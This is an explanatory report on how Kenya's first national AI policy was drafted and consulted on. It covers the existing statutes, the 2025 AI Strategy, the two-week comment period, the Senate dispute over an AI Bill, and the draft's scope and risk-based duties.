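# Kenya's first national AI policy: the drafting committee, the draft and the dispute over an AI law

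## What Kenya had before the policy: existing laws and the 2025 AI Strategy

Kenya is writing its first national policy on artificial intelligence. In January 2026 the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy launched a drafting committee with members from government, universities, civil society and start-ups. The Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet), a civil-society network on technology policy, is the lead implementing partner, and the British High Commission in Nairobi funds the process, iAfrica reported. The ministry published a draft on 21 July 2026, and allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) carried the call for public comment a week later. As of early December there was no report of the policy's adoption. However, a Senate committee had recommended shelving a rival AI Bill in favour of the policy, according to *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour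 of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026).

The committee could build on several Kenyan statutes that already apply to AI without mentioning it, and on the ministry's national plan, the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), published less than a year earlier. The effect of these texts depends on whether anyone has to obey them.

### Strategy, policy, bill and act

A strategy is a plan with goals, projects and a way to check progress. A policy is the government's stated position on a subject, which ministries should follow when they spend money, write rules or prepare legislation. Neither is law. A bill is a proposed law. It becomes an act, which courts and regulators can enforce, once Parliament passes it and the President signs it. Under Kenya's 2010 Constitution, only Parliament and bodies authorised by the Constitution or an act can make law. Ministers and regulators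 can issue binding regulations when they have that authority. A company that ignored the AI policy after its adoption would therefore break no law unless an act or a regulation imposed the same duty.

CIPIT, the law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, sorts the current documents in much the same way. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* describes the AI Strategy as setting the overall direction, the draft policy as one of several building blocks under it, and the AI Bill as the attempt to make AI governance binding.

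Accounts differ on whether the policy ranks above the strategy. Mary Kerema, the ministry's secretary for ICT and e-government, told iAfrica that the policy would be "the mother of emerging technologies", a framework from which strategies could then follow, which places the policy higher. But Kenya wrote its strategy first, and in it the ministry promised a policy "that aligns with the AI strategy", which seems to place the strategy higher. *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (Chepkorir, 2026) describes the policy as complementing the strategy, with neither above the other. It is hard to tell which text would prevail if they conflicted. This matters mostly inside government, where the same ministries will have to work from both.

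### The law that already reaches AI

Kenya has no statute on AI, as the ministry acknowledged in the AI Strategy. No Kenyan law defines the term either, according to *AI Watch*, the law firm White & Case's tracker of AI rules around the world. Kenya's general laws apply to an AI system only when it does something they already cover.

The Data Protection Act of 2019 comes closest to regulating AI as such. In White & Case's summary, the act lets people object when an important decision about them rests "solely" on automated processing, such as profiling. A decision is important enough if it changes their legal position or affects them significantly in some other way. Suppose a lending app refuses somebody a loan because a model gave them a poor score, and no employee looked at the case. The right applies because the decision is wholly automated and plainly matters to the applicant. If a loan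 officer sees the same score and signs the refusal, the lender can argue that the decision was not based "solely" on automated processing and the right no longer applies, even if the officer has always followed the score.

The provision's second limit is that it only protects individuals against specific decisions about them. It does not require developers to test a model before releasing it, and it is of little use to someone harmed by an AI system that made no decision about them, such as the subject of a faked video.

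The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 applies more narrowly to AI. It imposes duties on the owners and operators of systems that the state designates as critical information infrastructure, and White & Case reads it as covering AI systems that fall within that category. Software that helps balance the electricity grid might qualify, while a shop's chatbot presumably would not. The firm also lists the Consumer Protection Act of 2012, because people who buy AI products are consumers.

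The Communications Authority of Kenya operates under the Kenya Information and Communications Act. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, keeps a database of national AI policies. Its entries related to the OECD's *Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya* list the authority's remit as telecommunications, broadcasting, multimedia, cybersecurity, electronic commerce and the post, along with the interests of people who use these services. A telecoms company that builds AI into its network still answers to the authority for the network. The authority also works with technology firms through a regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tests a product under supervision and relaxed rules for a limited time. Kenya therefore already had some experience with sandboxes, which the ministry would later propose for AI.

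Neither of two attempts to write rules specifically for AI had succeeded by the time the policy work began. The Kenya Bureau of Standards published a draft code of practice on 8 April 2024 and took comments until 13 June. Under the draft, organisations would understand the setting in which an AI system will operate and put risk management and security in place. White & Case found no progress towards its approval since then. The other attempt was a bill written in 2023 by the Robotics Society of Kenya, a non-governmental body. It would have required people running a robotics or AI society to register with the state. The government did not back the bill, leading private companies opposed it, and it never reached Parliament.

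The ministry's AI Strategy lists the existing statutes among Kenya's strengths and says they offer "some redress mechanisms for misuse and AI harms". A few pages later it calls them insufficient for the complexities of AI and says the resulting uncertainty deters investment. The statutes do seem insufficient, given how much depends on the word "solely" and on what counts as critical infrastructure. The claim about investment is weaker. The strategy gives no example of an investor who stayed away, and it cites a $1 billion commitment by Microsoft and the Emirati technology company G42 as evidence of Kenya's appeal.

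### What is in the AI Strategy

The work behind the AI Strategy goes back to February 2018, when the government created a task force on blockchain and AI, according to the OECD. The task force's 2019 report described regulation as a balance between promoting innovation and competition and protecting consumers, market integrity, financial stability and human life. A ten-year digital master plan published in 2022 called for a national AI strategy, and drafting began in April 2024, according to CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*. EY's *Kenya releases the National AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) reports that the ministry launched the strategy on 27 March 2025.

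The drafters of the AI Strategy consulted widely before they had a text, through interviews, focus groups, town halls and an online survey that drew answers from 17 of Kenya's 47 counties. The public consultation on the draft itself lasted only six days, from 14 to 19 January 2025, according to White & Case. The published version still contains a drafter's reminder to expand one of the definitions.

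The plan rests on three pillars:

- **Digital infrastructure** runs from broadband and green power to hardware. The ministry wants three AI-capable data centres and a national semiconductor plant within five years.
- **Data** covers a national data policy, common standards for sharing datasets, and local data labs where researchers and developers can use clean ones.
- **Research and innovation** includes regional centres of excellence, support for start-ups, and a review of procurement rules so that government gives priority to AI products developed in Kenya.

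Four "enablers" support the pillars: governance, talent development, investment, and ethics, equity and inclusion. The ethics chapter makes one of the document's firmer proposals, a mandatory ethical impact assessment for AI in the public sector. It also proposes a way for citizens to complain, perhaps through the ombudsman. A strategy cannot make the assessment mandatory by itself. That would take a law, a regulation or at least a binding instruction to public bodies.

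Governance is the enabler that leads to the present policy. CIPIT picks out four steps in the ministry's plan for regulating AI:

- write a national policy on AI and emerging technologies that fits the AI Strategy;
- bring in a "soft" regulatory framework, meaning guidance, codes and standards that carry no penalties of their own;
- run regulatory sandboxes and use what they teach to shape the later rules;
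- develop an AI and Other Emerging Technologies Act, with regulations under it, as AI matures in Kenya.

Alongside these, the ministry included a review of employment, intellectual property and computer-misuse law, and a national institute for AI risk and safety. EY took the package as a sign that Kenya would introduce AI-specific regulation gradually, and advised companies to watch for it over five years.

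The ministry did not explain why soft rules should come before an act, but the sequence was probably a compromise between views raised in its consultation. Some survey respondents wanted AI to develop before anyone regulated it, while others wanted clear laws and policies from the outset. Focus-group participants warned that too much regulation could stifle smaller firms.

The AI Strategy contains no test for when AI has matured enough to need an act, such as a date, a level of adoption or a kind of incident. A senator who thinks an act is needed now and a ministry that thinks it is too early can both cite the same line, and the AI Bill of 2026 made that disagreement public.

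### In what sense the policy is the "first"

The drafting committee was carrying out a commitment the ministry had made well before January 2026. The AI Strategy's executive summary lists a national AI policy among the milestones that follow the initial investments. The strategy also includes "no specific policy on AI" in its table of the country's limitations, and writing one is the first project under its governance goal.

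Kenya has had its first national AI strategy since March 2025, and its first national AI policy is in draft. The press has used "policy" and "strategy" interchangeably. When the strategy was launched, The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* called Kenya the 16th African country with a national AI policy, while CIPIT gives the same ranking for strategies. Inside Privacy's *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025-2030* calls the 2025 document the country's first national AI strategy. iAfrica uses "first" for the draft policy in the sense that Kenya had no earlier government policy devoted to AI.

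The 2019 task force report and the draft standards code were earlier official texts on AI, though neither set government policy. Kenya is also not the first country in its region with a national AI policy. Chepkorir notes that Rwanda has had one since 2023.

### What reviewers found missing

The most serious weakness is fragmented regulation. The ministry itself described Kenya's regulatory environment for AI as fragmented, "with multiple bodies working independently without a unified approach". The AI Strategy's map of interested parties lists eight regulatory bodies, responsible for data protection, competition, administrative justice, standards, cybercrime, industrial property, copyright and banking. The list leaves out the Communications Authority, although the ministry that wrote the strategy is also the ministry for communications.

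The same map rates each group by its interest in the strategy and its influence over it. It lists developers, researchers and investors as groups that "must be involved". The drafters rated regulators high on influence and low on interest, and marked them as groups to be kept informed. That is an odd way to treat the bodies that would have to enforce any resulting rules, and it may partly explain why responsibility stayed scattered. The drafters gave KICTANet the same rating about a year before it became the lead partner on the policy.

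The ministry named the problem but did little in the plan to fix it. The project tables have columns for objectives, projects, outcomes and indicators, but not for the body in charge, the cost or the deadline. A few projects mention a five-year target. The Standard put the cost of the whole plan at Sh152 billion, a figure that does not appear in the AI Strategy. Without a named lead for each project, it is hard to see whom Parliament or the public could hold to account for a delay.

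CIPIT drew a similar lesson in 2026. It reads the plan as requiring coordination between institutions, cites the ministry's own concern about fragmented priorities, and considers the Cabinet committee on AI, which the government created on 30 June 2026, a step towards that coordination. It also sees a new risk of fragmentation, because Kenya is now developing an AI policy, a data governance policy and an AI Bill at once, and these need to be kept consistent.

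The indicators are also weak. For governance, the ministry counts policies implemented, standards adopted and laws reviewed or enacted. Those numbers rise whenever the government produces a document, whether or not any AI system becomes safer. The ethics chapter includes a measure that seems better, a fall in reported incidents of unsafe or harmful AI. But reports can also fall because people do not know where to send them, and the complaints mechanism that would collect them is only a proposal.

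Caroline Wanjiru Muchiri's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) credits the ministry with a clear vision, guiding principles and a consultative process, but argues that the ministry misunderstood the place of indigenous communities. In her reading, the plan treats them as sources of data, validators of systems and passive consumers, when they also create and look after the knowledge that useful AI would depend on. For example, a health tool that does not work in local languages cannot be used until the people who speak those languages adapt it. She adds that the ministry looked only to intellectual property law to govern such knowledge and left out communal structures under customary law. As a warning, she cites a compilation of African languages in which exclusive rights restricted further linguistic research.

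Part of this is a little harsh, since the AI Strategy has "participation and co-creation" among its principles and several of its consultations called for indigenous knowledge in AI systems. Her point about governance is stronger. The ministry's list of laws to review includes intellectual property but not customary law, so a community that objected to the use of its language or medical knowledge would find nothing in the plan about who should hear the objection.

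It is not yet known how much of this the ministry has done. Kenya's official entry in the OECD database, *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (OECD, 2026), dates from April 2026, a little over a year after the launch. It describes monitoring through the indicators and lists an evaluation as still to come.

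## How the policy was drafted and opened to public comment

The ministry promised a national AI policy when it launched the AI Strategy in March 2025. Less than three months later, KICTANet announced a plan to write one, but its partners at the time were two technology companies, not the ministry. The government's process started that November and ran for eight months before the ministry published a draft. The public then had two weeks to comment.

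### The June 2025 agreement with two AI firms

In June 2025 KICTANet signed a memorandum of understanding with MindHYVE.ai, a Californian AI company, and DV8 Infosystems, its integration partner, to develop Kenya's national AI policy together. According to *Kenya Partners with US AI Firms to Co-Create National AI Policy* (Waweru, 2025), they planned to refine the AI Strategy, bring in ethical and regulatory good practice and involve the public widely. A "Joint Policy Task Team" would steer the work, coordinate the experts and stay in touch with the government.

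Waweru's headline describes Kenya as the partner, but the signatories were a civil-society network and two companies. The team needs to stay in touch with the government, so it is presumably outside it. KICTANet could offer the ministry a text or advice, but it had no power to make government policy or to authorize a company to make it.

MindHYVE sells AI systems and stands to gain if the national policy calls for the kind it sells. Its founder, Bill Faruki, called the planned result "a national protocol for intelligence itself" and said his company was honoured to help design "cognitive infrastructure" for Kenya. Grace Githaiga, KICTANet's chief executive, was more restrained, welcoming technical partners who understood what the policy would mean for society and how urgent it was to get it right.

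It is unclear what came of the agreement. Neither company appears in the press accounts of the November workshop and the committee's launch, or in the ministry's call for comments. They may have kept working without publicity, but it seems more likely that the arrangement lapsed, since a company helping to write a country's AI policy would have good reason to advertise it.

### The inception workshop

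The ministry opened the official process on 18 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It did so at a workshop in a Nairobi hotel, organised with KICTANet and UK International Development, the name the British government uses for its aid work. TechAfrica News' *Kenya Launches Inception Workshop to Develop National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (2025) has the fullest account. Emmanuel Kata, the ministry's secretary for ICT and cybersecurity, gave the main speech on behalf of the principal secretary, the ministry's top civil servant for ICT. He said the policy should go beyond governance, prepare the digital economy for the future and give citizens more power.

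After a panel on opportunities and risks, the participants split into groups to discuss ethics, data governance, innovation and regulatory frameworks. Their ideas were meant to shape the policy's main chapters.

TechAfrica News names only the organisers: government officials, KICTANet's chairman Ali Hussein, and Charles Juma, who leads Britain's Digital Access Programme in Kenya. Short news items tend to list the most senior guests, so little can be inferred about who else attended. It is also unclear how many people from outside the three partner organisations helped to set the agenda.

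### The drafting committee and its timetable

The drafting committee started work in January 2026. Its members were to contribute knowledge of ethics, data governance, infrastructure and AI safety, and to write several drafts before the final one. iAfrica says the members included experts from international partners. Chepkorir, who calls the committee a technical working group, describes those partners as working alongside it rather than belonging to it. The two accounts leave unclear whether the British funders took part in the drafting or only paid for it.

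The ministry does not appear to have published a full list of the committee's members. One member is Elizabeth Orembo of Research ICT Africa, a policy research institute, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Elizabeth Orembo*. She also sits on the board of KICTANet, so KICTANet is linked to the committee's membership as well as running the process. Orembo works on AI and data governance in Africa and would be an obvious choice for the committee even without that link. Outsiders cannot judge how balanced the committee is from one name and a list of categories.

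The chair is also hard to identify. In its call for comments, the ministry asked people to write to the committee's "ChairPerson", care of the principal secretary, without naming them.

The committee planned five phases: scoping and talks with interested groups, drafting, consultation, finalisation and implementation. It fell behind during the drafting.

| Step | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
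| Sector roundtables | February 2026 | At least one roundtable took place |
| Substantial drafts | March 2026 | The ministry held a national dialogue on 9 March and published a draft on 21 July |
| Final text | June 2026 | No final text by early December |

The original plan was tight but workable, because solid drafts in March would have left the committee about three months to consult and revise. The final text was due by the end of June, but the ministry published its draft three weeks after that. Perhaps the missed deadline explains why the consultation was so short. More than four months after comments closed, there was still no final policy, so the ministry could have given people another month to read the draft without visibly delaying the final policy.

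### Roundtables, a webinar and the national dialogue

The committee planned to bring universities, civil society, the media, business and government into the February roundtables. Khusoko, a business news site, covered a "pre-consolidation" session where officials met companies and people from the technology community, and much of the discussion was about money. One speaker put global AI investment in the previous year at more than $200 billion and Africa's share at around 0.1 percent, which would be roughly $200 million. The speaker blamed unclear regulation and argued that investors need to know the rules will protect them. Others warned against a brilliant policy without the resources to carry it out. Government officials answered that private investors would have to lead, and planned a separate roundtable with business on opportunities, risks and guarantees.

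Several speakers also wanted AI teaching to begin in the public education system, since no private company could reach everyone. One said that planners think much more about producing AI than about who in Kenya will use it and whether those people will trust it. Speakers mentioned electronic waste, recent security breaches, and the energy and water that large computing sites use.

It would be unfair to judge the whole process by one session that was partly for business. The investment argument deserves some scepticism, though. Clear rules probably help investors, but so do electricity, customers and skilled staff, and the 0.1 percent figure is not evidence of which of these Africa lacked most.

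Other groups held their own events. Action Lab Africa ran the *AI & Emerging Technologies Public Participation Webinar* with the Institute of Design and Innovation to collect innovators' views for the policy, and registration sold out. In April, *Kenya eyes leadership in Africa's AI sector* (Etyang, 2026) reported on another roundtable, alongside an investment conference in Nairobi, where government and business leaders called for policy reform and spending on infrastructure and talent. It is not clear that anything from that meeting reached the drafting committee.

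On 9 March the ministry launched the National Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence to gather views on how Kenya should govern AI. It was the ministry's largest effort to involve the general public before July, and Digital Policy Alert records it as a step in making the policy. People at these events could share their worries and hopes but could not object to particular clauses, because the ministry had not yet published any.

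### Who pays, who writes and who could steer

The ministry will own the finished policy. KICTANet's work as implementing partner has included organising the workshop with the ministry and speaking publicly for the process. The British High Commission provides funding through its governance and digital transformation work, under a wider partnership between Kenya and Britain on responsible AI. Wilfred Omondi, the High Commission's adviser on emerging technology, told iAfrica that Britain would also offer expertise where needed.

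Neither government seems to have said how much Britain is spending, or whether the money covers only meetings and travel or also the fees of people who write the text. The second detail would be more useful than the total, because a consultant who writes the first version of a chapter can have much more say over a policy than a donor who only pays for hotel rooms.

The worry that outsiders might shape Kenya's AI rules is older than the British-funded process. When the ministry launched the AI Strategy, some people in technology policy thought it premature and too close to foreign models, notably the European Union's risk-based approach, according to Vellum's *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*. The arrangements for the policy give this worry some footing:

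- A foreign government finances the process and also supplies expertise to it.
- KICTANet, which runs the process, has worked with the same government before. In a post to its mailing list KICTANet reported that the two had handed over 150 computers to Mandera County, in Kenya's far north-east.
- KICTANet had earlier agreed to write the policy with two companies that sell AI.
- At the roundtable that Khusoko covered, a speaker promised that the output would be "relevant to the investor" and "relevant to the donor".

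The last remark listed the people a national policy is for in an odd order, but it may be innocent. The speaker went on to include start-ups and "anybody", and a ministry short of funds has good reason to write a policy that donors will later help carry out.

Omondi replied that no single person could deliver the policy and called it "a collective effort" for the Kenyan public. Githaiga likewise said that the policy would need public participation to reflect Kenyans' views. A broad committee offers some protection, because a donor would have to win over people with different interests. But a donor can still influence a collective effort by helping to choose its members, topics or experts, and the public cannot check those choices while the membership and funding terms remain unpublished.

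The draft offers some evidence against strong British influence. In it, the ministry commits Kenya to a dedicated AI law and a new council, whereas Britain's 2023 white paper on AI left oversight to existing regulators. The proposed Kenya AI Safety Institute looks like a British idea, since Britain set up the first such body in 2023, but the ministry had already planned a national institute for AI risk and safety in the AI Strategy, months before the British-funded workshop. The ministry also lists "strategic autonomy" among the policy's aims, which a donor seeking control would be unlikely to press for.

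None of this rules out less visible influence, but a text can resemble a foreign model simply because the drafters thought the model was good. Public evidence indicates that Britain helped get the policy written and perhaps affected how quickly this happened, but there is no good evidence that it decided what the policy contains. The case against the two companies is weaker still, because nothing ties them to the draft.

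### Fourteen days for written comments

The ministry called for comments on the draft in a notice dated 21 July 2026 (State Department for ICT and the Digital Economy, 2026). The deadline was 4 August, which gave people 14 days to respond, ten of them working days. Anyone who first heard of the draft from allAfrica's report of 28 July had a week.

William Kabogo, the Cabinet Secretary (minister) for ICT, invited innovators, researchers, universities, companies, civil society, students and "every citizen" to take part. He promised that the public's views would guide the country's use of AI. People could email their comments or send them on paper to the ministry's offices in Nairobi, and allAfrica also mentions an online platform. The ministry's notice listed no public hearings or forums.

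The Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy's *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence* came with a template. For each point, the writer had to fill in four things:

1. the section of the policy;
2. the exact wording of the provision in question;
3. the exact wording that should replace it;
4. the reason for the change.

With this format, a drafter who has hundreds of submissions can sort them by section and put a good replacement straight into the text, while a general complaint that AI is dangerous gives the drafter little to work with. But the format suits lawyers, large companies and policy groups, who routinely write this way. A farmer who got poor advice in her language from an AI service knows something the committee ought to hear, but she probably cannot turn it into an amendment to a numbered paragraph.

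The template is also awkward for anyone who thinks the draft leaves something out, because there is no existing wording to copy. The ministry did not say it would reject letters in another form, and a sensible official would surely read them, but some people will have taken the instruction to use the template as a condition.

The ICT ministry's 14-day comment period was longer than the six days it had allowed for the draft AI Strategy in January 2025, but shorter than the 60 days South Africa gave the public to comment on its own draft AI policy. South Africa's deadline was 10 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *South Africa publishes draft national artificial intelligence policy for public comment*. Other Kenyan ministries have also done more to consult the public. People Daily's *Govt extends public participation period on Kenya's e-commerce policy* (2025) reports that the State Department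 for Trade extended its deadline by two weeks and planned a forum in Nairobi that people could join in person or online. Capital FM's *Kenyans Given Until July 31 to Submit Views* reports that officials scheduled morning public forums on a draft intellectual property policy in 2026 and took written comments from people who could not attend.

### The Supreme Court's test

Kenyan ministries must consult the public when they make policy, because Article 10 of the Constitution makes public participation one of the national values that bind officials. The leading guidance on how much consultation is enough comes from the Supreme Court's 2019 judgment in *British American Tobacco Kenya v Cabinet Secretary for Health*. The company had challenged tobacco control regulations, partly on the ground that the health ministry had not consulted properly. The court rejected the challenge and set out principles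 for later cases.

The duty to organise participation falls on the public body, which cannot excuse itself by pointing out that no statute lays down a procedure. Participation has to be real and not a formality. People need reasonable notice and a reasonable opportunity to respond, and what is reasonable depends on the case. Oral hearings are not always necessary, since written submissions can be enough. A person who was not heard does not win on that ground alone. The court then listed what meaningful participation includes:

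- a subject that is clear to the public;
- clear and simple ways to take part;
- an opportunity for balanced influence from the public in general;
- commitment to the process;
- inclusive and effective representation;
- integrity and transparency;
- a public with the capacity to engage, which means that officials must first inform people about the subject.

The ministry handled the basics reasonably well by publishing the whole draft, announcing a deadline and offering several ways to reply. Asking for written comments is not a defect in itself. The 14-day comment period did not breach any fixed minimum, and a court would also consider the workshop, the roundtables and the national dialogue, which together show that the ministry did not introduce the policy without warning.

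The ministry looks weakest on capacity. It asked the public to read a long policy on a technical subject and redraft it within two weeks. Its notice is in English and mentions no Kiswahili version or plain summary. The national dialogue may have helped explain the subject, but it took place four months before there was a draft. Representation is also doubtful, because people with email and time to read policy documents had a fair chance to comment, while others had much less. The ministry already had warning of this problem, because its online survey for the AI Strategy had patchy reach.

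Commitment and transparency depend largely on what the ministry does with the comments. In its notice, the ministry promised only that they would "inform its review" of the policy. The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya opens draft AI policy for public consultation* reports a stronger promise, that the government would incorporate the feedback into the final text. The ministry cannot incorporate all of it, because some submissions will contradict others. But it can publish the submissions with a short answer to each main point, so that people can see which ones changed the text and why others did not.

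The consultation would probably survive a court challenge, though that is far from certain. The principles leave a lot to the circumstances, the ministry took several steps over eight months, and the tobacco regulations stood even though a large company complained about the process. But the earlier events would count for much less if a petitioner could show that the ministry finished the text without seriously reading the submissions. The ministry could still lower the risk by holding a few forums outside Nairobi before it adopts the policy.

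### What inadequate consultation cost the transport authority

Rules made without enough public participation can be annulled. On 8 September 2026 the Senate annulled three sets of rules from the National Transport and Safety Authority, citing a lack of public participation. According to allAfrica, the first set required safety equipment on school buses, such as mechanical signal arms and tracking systems; the second introduced inspections for certain vehicles, particularly those more than four years old; and the third covered the licensing and operation of commercial vehicles. The rules had been before the Senate since 10 June. If the authority still wants any of them, it will have to consult the public properly and make them again.

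The public had also accused the authority of acting without a clear legal mandate. But the Senate rejected the rules because of the complaint about consultation, despite the rules' aim of making roads safer.

The Senate annulled the transport rules under the Statutory Instruments Act, which lets Parliament strike down statutory instruments, the binding rules that public bodies make under powers from an act. The AI policy cannot be annulled this way because it is not a statutory instrument and does not bind drivers or companies. Somebody could still ask a court to set the policy aside under Article 10, but setting it aside would do less immediate harm because nobody would be relying on it as law.

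The greater risk comes later, because the ministry plans to base an AI act and regulations on the policy, and these would need their own public participation. If the ministry treats the two-week consultation in July and August as having settled the main questions, and then consults lightly on the binding rules, it could face the same outcome as the transport authority. A thin consultation now also gives opponents of a future AI law an easy argument against it.

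### Who commented and what they asked for

The ministry does not seem to have published the submissions or said how many it received. The most detailed one publicly available is from the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a digital-rights organisation based in Uganda. Kambua (2026) summarises it in *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*.

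CIPESA's first concern was duplication. In section 3.5.1 of the draft, the ministry commits the government to a new act on AI and emerging technologies, which would set up the Council and give it powers. The ministry does not mention there that the Senate was already considering an AI Bill. This is surprising because the Senate's committee had opened its own period for public comment on the bill in April, as Ngugi (2026) reported in *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*. Groups with small staffs therefore had about four months to respond to two overlapping proposals, and the ministry did not explain how they would fit together.

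Several of CIPESA's requests would turn principles into duties. It wanted developers of high-risk systems to carry out human rights and gender impact assessments, and oversight to begin before a system goes into use. In support of early oversight, it cited the High Court's 2025 ruling on Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises. A company may already have collected such data by the time a court rules, and people can't replace an iris as they would a password. CIPESA also asked for clear rules on liability when an AI system harms someone, and for a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

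CIPESA doubted that the Council would be independent enough. It asked for the Council to have explicit powers to audit, obtain information and enforce the rules, and to send its reports directly to Parliament. It also cautioned that many Kenyan institutions lack money and staff, so the government should be realistic about what it can enforce. That caution conflicts with some of CIPESA's own requests, because every new assessment needs somebody competent to read it. CIPESA recommended investing in the institutions and in keeping skilled people, which is sensible but leaves open what should come first if the money falls short.

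Its other requests included protection for workers who label data and moderate content, independent checks on what companies disclose about energy, water and electronic waste, and closer oversight of AI in elections and political advertising. They also included content moderation that works in African languages and regular reviews of the policy.

CIPESA asked for civil society to have a place on the steering committee, which Kambua describes as the top level of decision-making. KICTANet, a civil-society network, was the lead partner in the drafting, but it could organise the consultation very well and still leave other groups without a vote on the result.

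Students were also preparing a submission. On 6 August the Commonwealth of Learning's media centre for Asia (CEMCA) launched a Kenyan student group on AI governance, according to its *Kenya Strengthens Youth Participation in AI Governance through Commonwealth Student Community*. The centre's director encouraged the students to read the draft and write a joint response on subjects such as access to research, gig and data workers, local computing power, indigenous languages and students' creative work. CIPESA's list also included data workers and languages, and Muchiri had raised the treatment of indigenous knowledge in her review of the AI Strategy.

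The launch took place two days after the deadline, yet CEMCA calls the consultation "ongoing". Either the ministry was still accepting comments informally or the organisers had the date wrong. There is no sign of a formal extension. Even with an international organisation behind them, a group of students had only begun to organise when the official period was over, which suggests that two weeks was a short time in which to respond.

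Only two sets of comments are public, one from a rights organisation and one from a student network. Companies probably also commented, since they had the most practice with this kind of template and the clearest financial stake. Without the full set of submissions, nobody outside the ministry can tell whether business, civil society or individual citizens asked for the most changes, or who got the changes they wanted.

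### Where the draft stands

Digital Policy Alert changed the policy's status to "processing consultation" on 4 August. That status would place the policy in the fourth phase of the committee's plan, finalisation.

Public discussion continued while the ministry worked through the comments. In September policymakers and researchers met at Daystar University to discuss the risks of AI and hear the findings of the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) covered the meeting, and its headline suggests that the policy was not yet in place. By mid-October the Senate's ICT committee had rejected the AI Bill, according to *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026).

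A Kenyan ministry normally takes a national policy to the Cabinet for approval, and may then send it to Parliament as a sessional paper, a formal statement of government policy. No report of either step had appeared by early December 2026. The Cabinet had created its committee on AI on 30 June, the month in which the drafters had hoped to finish, so a group of ministers was in place to receive the text. On 4 December, Whitehead reported that the Senate committee had advised that the policy should come before the AI Bill, which suggests that the government had not yet adopted the policy.

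The same day, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes* that a government technical committee wanted a national defence against AI-enabled cyber threats. This could be the committee drafting the AI policy or a different body with a similar name. Either way, the proposal is separate from the AI policy and is not evidence that the policy is finished.

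## What the draft policy would require of AI systems

The draft, which the public had two weeks to read, covers much more than rules for AI. Khusoko lists its nine themes as research, innovation and commercialisation; the uses of AI in each sector; skills; environmental sustainability; governance and law; data; ethics, safety, security and inclusion; infrastructure; and sovereignty and strategic autonomy. Much of it is a plan for investment, in the hope of producing tools that warn farmers of drought or help clinics find tuberculosis sooner. Banks, hospitals and foreign software companies will probably look first at what the ministry wants from those who build, sell and use AI systems.

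These requirements are proposals for a later law. In *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data*, Ogada (2026) reports that the policy will guide an AI Governance Act and regulations, which would give the safeguards legal backing.

### Which technologies and which companies

The draft covers AI in every sector of the economy. It also covers any other technology that meets at least two of four tests:

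- the technology is evolving rapidly;
- it could combine with other technologies;
- existing law has gaps in dealing with it;
- it raises unresolved risks to ethics, safety or rights.

Khusoko's examples are blockchain, robotics, quantum computing and extended reality, which includes virtual and augmented reality. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback* adds the internet of things, autonomous systems and advanced communications.

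Most new digital technology would count as an emerging technology under the draft, because changing quickly and combining with other technology is enough to qualify. A fitness watch might qualify even if existing law dealt with it well and nobody had found a risk in it. The drafters could narrow the definition by also requiring either a legal gap or an unresolved risk. Otherwise, officials will have a lot of room to decide what qualifies.

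The draft would apply just as broadly to foreign companies. Issaias and Khaoma, lawyers at Bowmans Kenya, write in *Kenya’s AI governance framework continues to take shape* that it would cover a foreign provider if somebody in Kenya procures, deploys, accesses or relies on its system. It would also cover a provider whose system produces output that people use in Kenya or that has "direct and foreseeable effects" there. The ministry also includes cloud providers, data-annotation firms and companies that test AI for others.

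The draft policy exempts consumers who use AI tools for personal, non-commercial purposes, and researchers who work in controlled settings as long as their systems never reach the public. A university team that tests a diagnostic model on stored scans is exempt, but would presumably lose the exemption once a clinic used the results to treat patients.

The exemption for personal use seems to cover users but not the companies that provide the product. Somebody who plans a holiday with a chatbot has no duties, while the company that runs the chatbot still does. Awkwardly, the exemption would also cover a teenager who makes a faked sexual image of a classmate and earns no money from it, because that use is personal and non-commercial. Other laws would have to deal with the teenager. The ministry wants transparency and authenticity requirements for faked and AI-generated media, but these would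 probably apply to toolmakers and platforms.

### Risk tiers and the duties attached to them

The ministry proposes risk-based regulation, with stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm. Techpoint Africa describes tiers based on a system's impact, but neither it nor the Bowmans lawyers name the tiers or say how many there are. Only the high-risk tier is clearly described. Lower-risk systems would face "proportionate obligations", which could mean a short form or almost nothing.

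The threshold for high risk is also unclear. Ogada names loan approvals, recruitment, healthcare, insurance and government programmes as services that would face stricter controls. Software that looks for tuberculosis in X-rays is presumably high-risk. An app that tells farmers when to spray is harder to place, since a bad forecast could cost a family its harvest even though nobody made a decision about that family. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Kenya AI Policy Draft Released for Public Consultation* that the proposed Kenya AI Safety Institute would take part in risk classification, so borderline cases would probably go to it.

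The tiers resemble those in the European Union's AI Act, which critics had already described as a model for the AI Strategy. Ngugi also lists the European Union, Germany and Canada among the partners that supported the drafting, so Britain was not the only foreign backer. This support is weak evidence about where the tiers came from, since many governments now use tiers in their AI rules.

| Duty | Where it would apply |
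|---|---|
| Impact assessment | High-risk systems |
| Independent audit | High-risk systems |
| Human oversight | High-risk decisions about legal rights, health or public benefits |
| Incident reporting | Organisations that develop or use AI |
| Notice that one is dealing with AI | People who interact with an AI system |
| Explanation, human review and redress | People affected by important decisions |

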